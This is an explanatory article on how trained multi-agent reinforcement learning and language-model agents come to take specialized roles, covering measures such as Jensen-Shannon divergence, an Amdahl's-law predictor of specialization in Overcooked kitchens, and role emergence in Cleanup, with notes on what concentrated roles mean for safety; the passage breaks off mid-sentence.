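# How Trained AI Agents Fall into Specialized Roles, and What It Means for Safety

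## What a role is and how specialization is measured

A role is a stable pattern of behaviour that one agent shows and its teammates do not. Roles can emerge in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), which trains several AI agents at once, through trial, error and reward, in a shared environment. The agents may be small neural networks that steer characters around a grid, or language models that write software together. They often start with the same abilities and the same goal, but by the end of training one agent may do all the cleaning while another eats, or one may plan while the rest carry out the plan.

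Roles matter for AI safety because when a team divides its work, one member may end up as the only one with some ability, or in control of the whole team. The team may also behave in ways that nobody could have predicted by examining its members separately. Some researchers propose using specialization to make AI systems safer, by building them from specialists that are each too limited to do much harm alone.

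### Training two cooks

Picture a kitchen with two cooks, A and B, and a separate agent in control of each. Onions lie at one end, the serving hatch is at the other, and a pot stands between them. A soup needs somebody to carry onions to the pot and somebody to carry the soup to the hatch. (Overcooked, a cooking game that many researchers use to study cooperation, works roughly like this.)

Each agent has a policy, a function that takes what the agent observes and assigns a probability to each action available to it. The standard textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the training loop. The agents begin with random policies. At each step they all pick an action, the combined actions change the state of the kitchen, and each agent receives a new observation and a numerical reward. One complete run is called an episode. A learning algorithm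 uses the record of many episodes to adjust the policies, so that actions associated with high total reward become more likely.

The designer decides who gets the reward. Under individual reward, a cook might earn a point only for each soup it serves. Carrying onions then earns nothing directly, so both cooks have a reason to crowd the hatch. Under shared reward, both cooks earn a point whenever either one serves a soup, so A can carry onions full-time and still earn points as long as B keeps serving. But a cook who stands idle beside a busy partner earns those points too, and the learning algorithm has to work out whose actions produced them. Researchers call this task the credit assignment problem.

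Researchers usually train such teams in self-play, a term with two meanings. Albrecht and colleagues use "algorithm self-play" when all agents learn by the same method, though each may end up with its own policy. In "policy self-play", a single policy trains against itself. The difference matters for specialization because two copies of one policy have much less room to develop different behavior.

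A similar choice applies to the weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network that determine the policy. A and B can each have their own weights or use one common set, which is called parameter sharing. With sharing, the network stays the same size as agents are added and improves from every agent's experience, but all the agents have the same policy. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of two agents that must reach two different landmarks. The best solution sends one agent left and the other right, which the agents cannot learn with a single policy that treats them alike.

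A common fix is to add an identifying number to what each agent observes, so that one network can learn rules such as "if I am number 1, go left". *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that does this so that roles can form despite shared weights. The fix works in theory, though Albrecht and colleagues warn that the network may lack the capacity to hold several distinct strategies. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, illustrate the same worry with Adam Smith's pin factory, where making one pin takes up to eighteen different tasks. Learning all of them is hard for one shared policy, but a separate network for every worker is wasteful because many workers do similar things.

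Language-model agents can also be trained with a setup between fully shared and fully separate models. Developers can freeze one large model and give each agent its own adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights added to it, or they can let agents with related jobs share a model while the others keep their own. According to *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training such teams, fully separate models encourage specialization but take more memory and computation. Language-model agents can even specialize with identical weights, because each one works from its own instructions and message history. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) call this "context-level" specialization, as opposed to "weight-level" specialization.

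Chance also affects which agent takes which role. Nothing in the kitchen favours A over B for carrying onions, so the outcome depends on the training seed, the number from which the computer generates all the random choices in a training run. If A happens to carry a few onions in an early episode that goes well, training makes A a little more likely to carry them again. This makes serving a little more worthwhile for B, and the difference reinforces itself. Another seed may produce the reverse arrangement, or no division at all. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, whose agents have private adapters, trace "which agent drifts toward which role" to the random starting weights of those adapters. The seed also sets the opening states of their games and the actions that the agents happen to sample, and the training method amplifies whichever behaviour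 first scores above average. A result from one seed is therefore little evidence of how often the same training recipe would produce the same roles.

### Roles, ranks and castes

*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) treats an agent as having a role only if its behaviour follows a discernible pattern and an observer can measure how far it differs from that of the others in the group.

A role is assigned if somebody wrote it into the agent's instructions ("you carry the onions") and emergent if it arose from training or interaction. The label depends on how the role arose, since an agent could end up carrying onions either way. The two often mix in language-model teams. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that systems with assigned roles regularly show behaviour that nobody designed. The teams of Zarov and colleagues are even harder to classify because one agent, the "CEO",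 hires the others and writes their job descriptions. Each specialist's role is assigned, but no human chose it, and training shapes the CEO's choices.

Biologists have debated roles and specialization for a century, and several of their terms also apply to AI. According to *Mutualism and division of labour*, a group has division of labour when its members show non-random specialization on different tasks. Division of labour is a property of the group and comes in degrees. It isn't necessarily beneficial, since it can arise spontaneously or through manipulation and coercion.

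Rank concerns who gives way to whom. In *DomArchive*, a collection of a century's data on animal dominance, two animals have a dominance relationship when one typically yields to the other, and the hierarchy is the network of all such relationships. Rank is separate from the division of labor. Two cooks could both do every job in the kitchen and still have a rank order, if one always steps back when both reach for the pot, or they could split the work cleanly without either ever yielding. The agent that eats the most is not necessarily the dominant one. Primate researchers assumed it was in the mid-twentieth century, according to *The centennial of the pecking order*, but then found that aggression and access to food often did not go together.

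A caste is a role that an individual keeps for life and that others cannot readily take over. The clearest cases are social insects, where one or a few queens monopolize reproduction and the workers do nearly everything else. Physical differences can also fix the division of labour. *Body Size and Behavioural Plasticity Interact* reports that worker castes in some ants differ more than fiftyfold in size. But plenty of insect specialization is less rigid. *Social Task Regulation in the Dimorphic Ant, Pheidole pallidula* says it can last from a few days to a whole life, and treats a colony's ability to fill in for missing workers as an empirical question. The robot footballers described in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) have roles but not castes, because they swap attack and defence during a match.

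An individual's role can result from its circumstances, although all these terms make it easy to assume that the cause lies inside the individual. *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* illustrates this with rush-hour traffic, which happens because most people work the same hours, not because of each driver's personal history. Similarly, a cook may carry onions all day because of where it stands and what its partner does, even if it has no particular tendency to carry onions.

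### Measuring how differently agents act

To measure specialization, experimenters usually record a run of the trained cooks, sort what they do into high-level actions such as "put an onion in the pot" or "serve a soup", and calculate how frequently each cook does each action. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) call a team generalist when every member does all the subtasks and specialist when members keep to different ones. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how different two sets of frequencies are, to place actual pairs between these two extremes.

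Write P(a) for the share of cook A's actions that are of type a, and Q(a) for cook B's share. Let M be the average of the two, M(a) = ½[P(a) + Q(a)]. The JSD is the average distance of the two cooks from M:

JSD = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)]

If cook A spends 80% of its actions on onions and 20% on serving, and cook B does the reverse, the average M is 50% onions and 50% serving. For cook A, the onion term is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.542 and the serving term is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = −0.264. These add up to 0.278. By symmetry, cook B's terms also add up to 0.278, so the JSD is about 0.28.

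That looks low for two cooks with such different working days. The scale is far from linear, as other mirror-image splits show:

| Cook A's split (cook B has the reverse) | JSD | Square root of JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 80/20 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 90/10 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 100/0 | 1 | 1 |

Mieczkowski and colleagues set the threshold between generalists and specialists at 0.5, so the 80/20 cooks would count as generalists. With two tasks, a pair whose splits mirror each other needs roughly 89/11 to cross that threshold.

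The last column is there because some papers, such as *HyperMARL* (2024), use "JSD" for the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. The range from 0 to 1 holds for two agents and base-2 logarithms. With the same base, three agents with no overlap would score about 1.58.

*Individual specialization in multi-task environments with multiagent reinforcement learners* (2019) uses a simpler index for one agent with two tasks: the difference between the two task counts, divided by their sum. Each of the 80/20 cooks scores 0.6. Two cooks who both spend 80% of their time on onions would also score 0.6 each, even though their JSD is 0. The index measures how narrow an agent is, but not whether its teammates are narrow in the same way.

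The JSD also can't separate what an agent tends to do from where it happens to be, because action frequencies reflect both. Suppose both cooks follow the same policy, "do whichever job is nearest", but A starts beside the onions and B beside the hatch. Their JSD could come close to 1, even though they would trade jobs if they traded places. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) defines a measure called System Neural Diversity as the average distance between teammates' policies over the same observations. It would be zero for this pair.

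### Different behaviour and different ability

A pair of cooks with a JSD of 1, in which A never serves and B never touches an onion, could have reached that split in at least two ways. Each cook may be able to do the whole job, with the split merely saving walking. This is behavioural specialization, in which the agents do different things when they are together. Or A may never have learned to serve. This is capability specialization, in which the agents differ in what they can do, even when each is alone. Mieczkowski and colleagues define specialization broadly enough to cover both, as differentiation of "policies, capabilities, or roles", but they measure behaviour. An agent that never takes an action in a recorded run may still take it in another situation.

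The difference matters a lot for safety, because if A has merely left the serving to B, A's narrow behavior does not limit what A could do once B breaks down or leaves.

A solo test checks whether an agent can do the whole task without its partner. Mao and Perrault ran each trained agent alone in the same kitchen and counted the soups it delivered. An agent that delivered soups alone could do the whole task, however it had divided the work with its partner.

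Failure is harder to interpret. If a counter cuts the kitchen in two, with the onions on one side and the hatch on the other, even a perfect cook scores zero alone. We can conclude from the zero that the team's soups required two cooks, but not whether either cook lacked a skill. An agent that has never been without a partner may also fail because it stands at the counter waiting for one, even though it could do the missing steps if prompted. Failing is therefore only weak evidence that an agent lacks an ability, although passing is good evidence that it has one. A fairer test of whether A can do B's work would be to move A to B's side of the counter and put a competent partner on the other side.

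When agents share all their weights, there is less to test, because the network can do as cook A whatever it can do as cook B, given B's instructions and history. But the agents' access to tools can still differ. In Zarov and colleagues' teams, the CEO decides which tools each specialist gets, so a specialist without a web browser cannot browse the web, however capable its model is.

### Three questions about any set of roles

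Roles may concentrate capability or control in particular agents. Capability is concentrated if only one cook can serve, and solo tests provide direct evidence of this. Control is concentrated if one agent assigns the work or the others usually defer to it. An agent can have control without capability, as when a planner that cannot cook directs the others. Concentration also makes a team fragile. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists, among the ways teams fail, a required role that is missing, overconcentrated or held by an unsuitable agent.

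Whether roles make behaviour harder to predict depends on which of three things is being forecast: whether roles will form, which agent will take which role, or whether the roles will persist. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) treats the unpredictability of emergent behaviour as a safety risk, but "unpredictable" could refer to any of the three. An engineer might be nearly certain that the two cooks will divide the work and still have no better than even odds of guessing which one will handle the onions. Watching the trained pair shows who does what in that run, but not whether the arrangement will survive a new kitchen or a new partner. Researchers can test the effect of a new partner through cross-play, which means pairing agents from different training runs.

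A designer might be able to steer the roles by changing the reward, sharing or separating the agents' weights, rearranging the kitchen, or rotating partners during training. Each of these might affect whether roles form without determining which agent takes which role, or the other way round. Training may also change what an agent does without changing what it can do. For example, if a penalty keeps A away from the hatch, A may still know how to serve soup.

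## Two cooks in Overcooked: which tasks produce specialists

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a busy kitchen together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version to study how well trained agents play with unfamiliar partners, especially humans (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two players share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, whoever did the work. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever it faces, for example by placing an onion on a counter. Onions and dishes never run out, and the researchers scored each pair over 400 steps.

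The rules don't mention roles, but a kitchen's layout can make specializing more or less useful. In Cramped Room, one of the five kitchens that Carroll and colleagues designed, the main difficulty is that the players bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is better placed to load the pots and the other to deliver. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around it. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup alone, so the layout guarantees separate roles. Most kitchens don't settle whether players will specialize, and Mieczkowski and colleagues, who set the JSD threshold of 0.5 between generalist and specialist pairs, tried to predict whether trained agents would.

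### When a second generalist helps

People also tend to specialize when they work together, but the best amount of specialization is poorly understood, according to *A Normative Account of Specialization* by Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues. Their approach starts with generalists, such as two cooks who each make whole soups alone. If the cooks never get in each other's way, they make twice as many soups as one cook and have little reason to divide the work. If they keep queuing for the same pot, the second cook adds much less, and dividing the work becomes more attractive.

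To put a number on this, the researchers adapted Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a program runs on several processors when parts of it have to run one step at a time. The kitchen version is:

S = 1 / Σ [f(i) / s(i)]

The sum runs over the subtasks i, such as fetching onions or cooking. f(i) is the share of a lone cook's time that subtask i takes, so the shares add up to 1. s(i) is how many times faster the team does that subtask when as many cooks as possible work on it at once. With two cooks, s(i) is 2 if both can work on it at once and 1 if only one can. S is the speed-up of the whole team compared with one cook, so for two cooks it lies between 1 and 2.

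A subtask can have a low s(i) because equipment is scarce or because the only route to it is too narrow for two cooks. The researchers used walking distances to estimate how long each subtask takes, and counted cooking as 10 time steps.

Suppose a soup takes a lone cook ten minutes, six of them at the pot. With a single pot, s is 1 for the pot work and 2 for the rest:

S = 1 / (0.6/1 + 0.4/2) = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25

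We can check this by timing the cooks. They start together, each spend four minutes on the other work, and then take turns at the pot for six minutes each. That makes two soups in 16 minutes, or one every eight minutes instead of every ten. With a second pot, nobody has to wait, and S = 1 / (0.6/2 + 0.4/2) = 2. Adding cooks helps less than adding a pot. Five cooks with one pot would reach only 1.47, and no number of cooks would get past 1.67.

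The prediction is that pairs will specialize where S is low and act as generalists where S is high, but the formula doesn't calculate how fast specialists would be. In the one-pot kitchen, a cook who stays at the pot and a partner who does everything else could finish a soup every six minutes once they got going, a speed-up of 1.67. Two generalists could match that by staggering their work, with one at the pot while the other is busy elsewhere. The formula leaves out both possibilities because Amdahl's law assumes that subtasks happen one after another, as Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge. A low S therefore means that generalists who work in step will waste time, but they may be able to avoid this by staggering their work instead of specializing.

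### What 3,200 kitchens produced

For their first experiment, the researchers generated 3,200 kitchens from 14 floor plans. They varied the number and position of the workstations and used five recipes with one to three ingredients (onions, sometimes with a tomato). In each kitchen, they trained two agents with separate networks for 10 million time steps. Two agents acting at random will hardly ever serve a soup, so each agent also earned rewards for useful steps, such as adding an onion that the pot still needed. These rewards gradually shrank to zero over the first quarter of training.

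The researchers trained each pair with five seeds and kept the run that earned the most. Of the pairs they kept, 74.9% were specialists and 25.1% were generalists. Most were at an extreme, with 48.9% having a JSD above 0.9, which means almost no overlap, and 22.3% having one below 0.1. Nearly all the rest were on the specialist side of the threshold.

As the formula predicts, the average JSD was higher in kitchens with one pot (0.77) than in those with two (0.57). Adding other workstations made no significant difference. The average JSD also rose with bottlenecks in the floor plan, from 0.61 in the most open kitchens to 0.86 in the most constricted. The researchers measured bottlenecks by counting how many of the shortest routes between places run through the same passage.

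They also report that longer recipes led to more specialization, but their detailed figures suggest that the tomato, rather than recipe length, made the difference. Soups made of one, two and three onions averaged 0.56, 0.65 and 0.59, while the two recipes with a tomato averaged 0.82 and 0.77. A second kind of ingredient may give the cooks a more natural way to divide the work, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

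Overall, the correlation between S and the JSD was −0.486, which is moderate and in the predicted direction. It varied a lot between floor plans, from −0.70 in an L-shaped kitchen to −0.24 in one called "two islands". In three of the 14 floor plans, the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

A simple classifier that used only S to sort pairs into specialists and generalists was right 74.2% of the time. Guessing "specialist" every time would have been right for 74.9% of all the pairs, but the researchers had weighted the classifier to give the rarer generalists more influence, which lowers accuracy. Its specialist predictions were right 93% of the time and its generalist predictions 46%. Both figures are well above the shares of specialists and generalists in the data, so S does carry information, though it is much better at identifying kitchens that will produce specialists than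 kitchens that won't.

Pairs also specialized more in larger kitchens, even after the researchers controlled for pots and bottlenecks. The "big room" kitchen averaged a JSD of 0.73 and "cramped room" 0.60. If crowding alone drove specialization, "cramped room" would have had the higher score.

The second experiment therefore kept every kitchen at five squares by five. It used six arrangements of walls, one or two pots, and soups of one to three onions, with ten seeds for each combination. Keeping only the best seed, as before, left 81 specialist and 59 generalist pairs. The correlation with S strengthened to −0.667, and the classifier's accuracy on cases it hadn't seen rose to 90.9%.

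Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute the larger share of generalists (42%, up from 25%) partly to the fixed size. That is plausible, but they also dropped the tomato recipes, which had produced the most specialization. The 90.9% accuracy figure is also based on few cases. The researchers averaged over workstation positions, which left 36 combinations of walls, pots and recipe, and their published error figures are consistent with a test on just eleven of these, with one mistake. The correlation is better evidence than the accuracy figure that the formula works in small kitchens.

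### When specialists are a sign of hard learning

In the third experiment, the researchers compared a small kitchen with six larger versions in which the best way to cook stayed the same. In one type of larger kitchen, the agents could walk around the added space. In the other type, they couldn't reach it, so they worked in the same area as before but received a larger image of the kitchen.

Extra squares can make learning harder even if no cook ever stands on them. Each agent observes the kitchen as a grid with 27 numbers per square, so a five-by-five kitchen gives it 675 numbers and a ten-by-ten kitchen 2,700. The agent has to learn which of these matter. The results for the smallest and largest kitchens were:

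| Recipe and kitchen | Average JSD | Average reward | Runs with a usable JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One onion, smallest | 0.75 | 24.8 | 10 of 10 |
| One onion, largest, added space reachable | 1.00 | 24.3 | 8 of 10 |
| One onion, largest, added space unreachable | 0.58 | 26.3 | 8 of 10 |
| Three onions, smallest | 0.31 | 13.7 | 10 of 10 |
| Three onions, largest, added space reachable | 0.75 | 6.7 | 8 of 10 |
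| Three onions, largest, added space unreachable | 0.71 | 6.5 | 5 of 10 |

For the three-onion soup, the best strategy is for both cooks to be generalists, with a JSD of 0, according to Mieczkowski and colleagues. Yet as the reachable space grew, pairs specialized more and earned about half as much. The last column also shows that in some runs the agents learned so little that they took no meaningful actions, leaving no behaviour to measure.

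With one-onion soup, however, specialization rose with the reachable space but the reward hardly changed. So specialists don't always do worse, and when the whole job is short, agents can do about as well whether or not they specialize.

The researchers conclude that agents specialize more in a larger observed world even when they have no more space to explore. Their statistics support this only partly. When agents couldn't reach the added space, the JSD for three-onion soup was almost uncorrelated with kitchen size (−0.04). But all six enlarged kitchens had a higher average JSD (between 0.48 and 0.99) than the smallest. The first enlargement had a big effect, and further ones didn't consistently add to it.

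Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that hard learning produces specialists because a specialist's policy is simpler, covering fewer routes and workstations. For example, a cook may have learned to bring onions to the pot while its partner serves. To become a generalist, it would also have to learn to fetch a dish, fill it and find the hatch. While it is learning to handle dishes, it delivers fewer onions, the pair serves fewer soups, and training pushes it back to carrying onions. The arrangement is a local optimum, where every small change reduces the number of soups served, but a large change by both cooks would increase it.

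These results give developers a reason to doubt that a task calls for specialists just because trained agents divide the work neatly. The division may just be the first arrangement that worked. A developer could test this by training the same pair in a smaller version of the task and checking whether the division disappears and the reward goes up. It would also help to vary the training. Each agent here had a small network, with two layers of 64 units, so part of the bias may come from that choice and not from reinforcement learning in general.

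### Changing the kitchen to change the roles

Developers who want agents to take different roles usually change the training algorithm. Mieczkowski and colleagues propose changing the environment instead, and the second experiment suggests that this can work. Adding a second pot lowered the average JSD from 0.68 to 0.28. The average reward rose from 14.9 to 18.9, but a second pot would help almost any pair, so the gain isn't evidence that generalists cook better.

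Walls increased specialization only when they obstructed a lot. Five of the six arrangements, including a fully open room and one with two dividers, had an average JSD between 0.30 and 0.40. Only a long divider raised it to 0.75, and the average reward in that kitchen was about 12, compared with about 18 in the others. A designer can evidently use obstacles to produce roles, but this may reduce output by a third.

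Adding a second pot makes it less likely that one cook will only carry onions, but if the layout is the same for both cooks, chance still decides which one would. An asymmetric layout can also determine which cook takes which role. In Forced Coordination, for example, the side where a player starts determines what it can do.

Even whether roles form can depend on chance. In the smallest kitchen of the third experiment, ten pairs cooked three-onion soup using the same algorithm, and only the seed differed. Their average JSD was 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.48, which is about what we would get if three pairs specialized completely and seven not at all. The results of the first two experiments don't show this variation because the researchers kept only the best seed, so the percentages describe the most successful pair from each kitchen.

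Mieczkowski and colleagues didn't test the agents alone, so we don't know whether a specialist could do the whole job. Agents that specialized because the whole job was too hard to learn may well lack the other skills it requires, but those that specialized because there was only one pot may have them.

### Larger teams and other tasks

Both cooks in these experiments start with the same abilities. If one walked faster or could carry more, the pair would have a reason to specialize that the formula doesn't include. The formula also leaves out the overhead of coordinating a larger team and the possibility that cooks swap roles. A pair that trades jobs halfway through can have a JSD near 0, just like two cooks who each make whole soups, because the measure adds up each cook's actions over the entire run.

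A later version of the paper adds two standard benchmarks for multi-agent learning. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a team of units fights a battle, and any number of them can act at once. In the Multi-Particle Environment, simple agents move around a plane, and only one agent can use a bottleneck at a time. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that specialization closely matched the formula's predictions at both extremes. This extends the result beyond kitchens, but it is an easier test because it only requires distinguishing opposite cases.

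Amdahl's law also limits how much faster language models can write software by working together. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five identical agents 20 programming subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 of the subtasks were independent, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on others. For five agents, the law limits the speed-up to about 3.6 in the parallel version and 1.2 in the serial one. The teams mostly stayed below these limits. Extra agents helped most with parallel work and sped up serial work by almost nothing, while using several times as many tokens, the units of text developers pay for.

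Those agents didn't learn roles. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance in one condition and let the agents choose in the other. The median speed-up was 1.36 with assigned work but 0.88 with free choice, which is slower than a single agent. Agents that chose for themselves overwrote each other's files and started subtasks before the groundwork was done. So even among agents with equal abilities, dividing the work can prevent conflicts, a benefit the kitchen formula doesn't count.

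Specialists can also be too rigid. In *Too Many Specialists*, Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) simulated a kitchen in which the cooks follow fixed rules and don't learn. Some cooks refuse any job outside their speciality. When every cook did this, the team completed significantly fewer meals, because a cook that only grilled would stand idle while others needed help. The cooks also split into groups that worked only with their own kind. The team recovered part of the loss when the specialists looked for collaborators, because they then found suitable work sooner. The simulation shows that such cooks can reduce the number of meals a team completes, but not how often training would produce them, because the researchers programmed the refusals.

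Robots that specialize in consecutive steps have a related problem. *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compares generalists, which do a whole transport job, with pairs in which a "dropper" leaves objects in a storage area and a "collector" picks them up there. The generalists did better, mainly because neither specialist could contribute without the other. The experimenters also evolved each behaviour with one robot in the arena before putting two in together, which may have made the specialists do worse.

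Two of the collectors had scored equally well when evaluated individually, but when paired with the same dropper, one formed the best specialist team and the other the worst. The better one searched the whole storage area, while the other kept circling on one side and presumably missed objects that landed elsewhere.

Whether specialists are worth having also depends on how the team earns its reward. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* breaks the reward into two steps: one rule turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score for that task, and another combines the task scores into a reward for the team. Suppose two cooks each divide one unit of effort between onions and serving, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores:

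- If the cooks' efforts on a task add up, two cooks who split their time evenly score 1 on each task. Two specialists also score 1 on each, so specializing makes no difference.
- If only the larger effort on each task counts, the even splitters earn 0.5 and the specialists earn 1.
- If only the smaller effort counts, as when two people have to lift a heavy pot together, the even splitters earn 0.5 and the specialists earn nothing.

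All three cases have the same number of pots, so a designer who wants to predict or influence roles has to look at the scoring as well as the floor plan.

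## Cleaners and eaters: language models trained on the Cleanup game

Cleanup, like Overcooked, is a game that researchers use to study cooperation. Agents score by eating apples from an orchard, but apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no points, and an agent cannot eat while it is cleaning. In Overcooked, by contrast, every job helps make soup, and every soup earns points for both cooks.

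### A job that pays nothing

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of Cleanup in which five agents share a grid and get one point for each apple they eat. At each time step, new waste appears in the river with a probability of 50%, until waste covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and at 40% they stop growing. Every game starts just past that point, so no agent can score until at least one of them removes some waste.

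If enough others are cleaning, an agent earns more by staying in the orchard. If every agent stays there, they all earn nothing. To define such a dilemma precisely, let C(n) be the average score of the agents that cooperate (here, by cleaning) when n of the N agents do so, and D(n) the average score of the rest. Hughes and colleagues call a game a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

- Everyone does better when all cooperate than when nobody does: C(N) > D(0).
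- Cooperating with everyone else is better than cooperating while the others exploit you.
- Not cooperating pays better, D(n) > C(n), when few others cooperate ("fear"), when many do ("greed"), or in both cases.

They confirmed that Cleanup qualifies by training groups in which some agents had no means of cleaning, and comparing the scores.

### How earlier learners divided the work

Ordinary reinforcement learners that each maximized their own apples failed to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave their agents a form of "guilt", a penalty for being ahead of the others:

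penalty for agent i = β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e(i) − e(j), 0)

The sum runs over the other agents j, e is a running total of each agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With five agents and β = 0.05, an agent 10 points ahead of each of the others loses half a point at every step. It can shrink the penalty by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned. But guilty agents were easy to exploit, so the penalty worked only if most of the group had it. "Envy", a penalty for being behind, did not help in Cleanup.

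Another approach was to let agents reward each other. Agents struggle to learn this by trial and error because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many games later. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) solved this with LIO, a method that calculates how a reward will change the recipient's next policy update and how that change will affect the giver's score. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent specialized in cleaning while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Ordinary learners also cleaned, but then competed for the apples.

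Payments may not have been necessary, though. *D3C* (2020), which presents a rival method, points out that this version was easier than the original: apples grew fast, and agents could face in only one direction. In its tests, ordinary learners also reached the best total score.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, tied roles directly to the sharing of reward. In their method, RESVO, each agent i learns what share w(i, j) of its own reward r(i) to pass to each agent j, and how much to keep. Agent j then learns from the total

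w(j, j) × r(j) + Σ w(i, j) × r(i)

where the sum runs over the other agents. If an eater with 10 apples passes on a share of 0.3, the cleaner receives 3 points. RESVO represents an agent's role as the list of shares that it receives, and feeds this list into the agent's policy. Two further training terms limit how many independent patterns the lists can contain and keep each agent's role consistent with its long-run behaviour.

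In the two-agent game, the eater learned to share its reward with the cleaner, but the cleaner shared almost nothing in return. With ten agents on a larger map, RESVO scored about twice as much as LIO. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to RESVO's stable roles, since LIO's agents kept switching jobs, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Adding RESVO's role terms to two other reward-sharing methods improved both, which is better evidence for their explanation.

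The designer sets the number of roles in RESVO. The method did well with two to four roles but much worse with one or nine. Li and colleagues warn that fixed roles may be unfair to agents that earn less, and that shifting roles may be more robust when the task changes.

These results depend heavily on the details of each experiment. In Li and colleagues' two-agent game, agents trained with the D3C method hardly cleaned, but the paper *D3C* reports a nearly optimal score in what appears to be much the same game.

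### Getting a small language model to play

Mao and Perrault made cleaning worthwhile in a simpler way, by giving every agent the whole team's score. A cleaner then gets the same score as an eater, so the agents no longer face a social dilemma, though they still have to learn to do different jobs.

Seven agents played games of 150 steps, all using the same frozen language model, Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters. When Mao and Perrault asked the model for basic actions such as moving, turning or firing the cleaning beam, the team never scored. The model fired the beam 95.8% of the time and never turned, even when the only dirt in view was in another direction. In one example, the agent faced west while the dirt was to the north, so the beam hit sand.

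Training made this worse, raising the share of beam-firing to 98.4%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the agent tries, and none of its attempts scored.

They therefore gave each agent a menu of larger actions, such as "eat apple" or "clean dirt" at a particular spot, or "go to the river". The model picks an option by its letter, and ordinary software finds the route, turns the agent and carries out the action. The menu shows only actions that are currently possible, so "eat apple" appears only when an apple is in view. Each choice covers two or three steps of the game on average, so the model has fewer decisions to learn from one final score.

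Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, drafted the list of actions from the game's source code. An algorithm then analysed games of random play to work out when to hide each action. It adopted a rule only if the rule accounted for at least five failed attempts and would not have hidden any successful one. The rules therefore hide impossible actions without favouring any strategy or role.

With the menu but no training, the team still scored zero in Cleanup.

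### How small differences grow into roles

Each agent had its own adapter, and training changed only the adapters. The adapters' random starting weights and the random sampling of choices made the agents act slightly differently from the start.

In each round of training, the seven agents play four games. The algorithm compares each game's team score R with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the four:

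advantage = (R − μ) / σ

Suppose the team eats 0, 10, 20 and 50 apples in four games. The average is 20 and the standard deviation is 18.7, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every agent gets the same advantage for a given game. Training makes each agent's own choices in the 50-apple game more likely and its choices in the 0- and 10-apple games less likely.

Suppose that, in the 50-apple game, agent 0 happened to clean a lot and agent 1 happened to eat a lot. Training shifts agent 0's adapter towards cleaning and agent 1's towards eating. In the next round, the river is a little cleaner, so there are more apples for agent 1. Games in which both agents stick to these jobs tend to score highest, so training reinforces the difference again. The menu probably helps keep the agents in these roles, because an agent at the river usually sees dirt and no apples, and so mostly gets to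 choose cleaning.

When all seven agents share one adapter, the 50-apple game pushes the same weights towards both cleaning and eating, and any resulting change affects every agent. If they all lean towards eating, nobody keeps the river clean, and if they all lean towards cleaning, nobody eats. Mao and Perrault saw the score occasionally jump to about 55 apples and then fall back.

A shared adapter could still work in principle, because agents with the same policy can do different jobs depending on where they stand or on their agent numbers, which appear in the prompts that Mao and Perrault print. Its failure therefore shows that training didn't find such a policy, not that none exists.

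An agent that stood still throughout the 50-apple game also gets an advantage of 1.60, so training makes standing still more likely.

### Three eaters, three cleaners and one idle agent

After training, the seven agents had taken on different roles without any instructions to do so. Three eaters stayed around the orchard and ate about 57 to 60 apples each. Three cleaners stayed by the river and ate nothing. The seventh agent hardly moved. Mao and Perrault call it a helper but don't identify anything it contributed.

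The apple counts don't fit the team's overall score. Three eaters with 57 to 60 apples each would total at least 171 apples, but the team averaged 93.25 over 20 test games, with a standard deviation of 16.84. Mao and Perrault don't explain the difference. The counts may come from another set of games, so the clear split between eaters and cleaners is better evidence than the exact numbers.

They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They also tried each version in Overcooked's Asymmetric Advantages kitchen and in Commons Harvest, where seven agents eat apples from six patches that regrow only if some apples remain:

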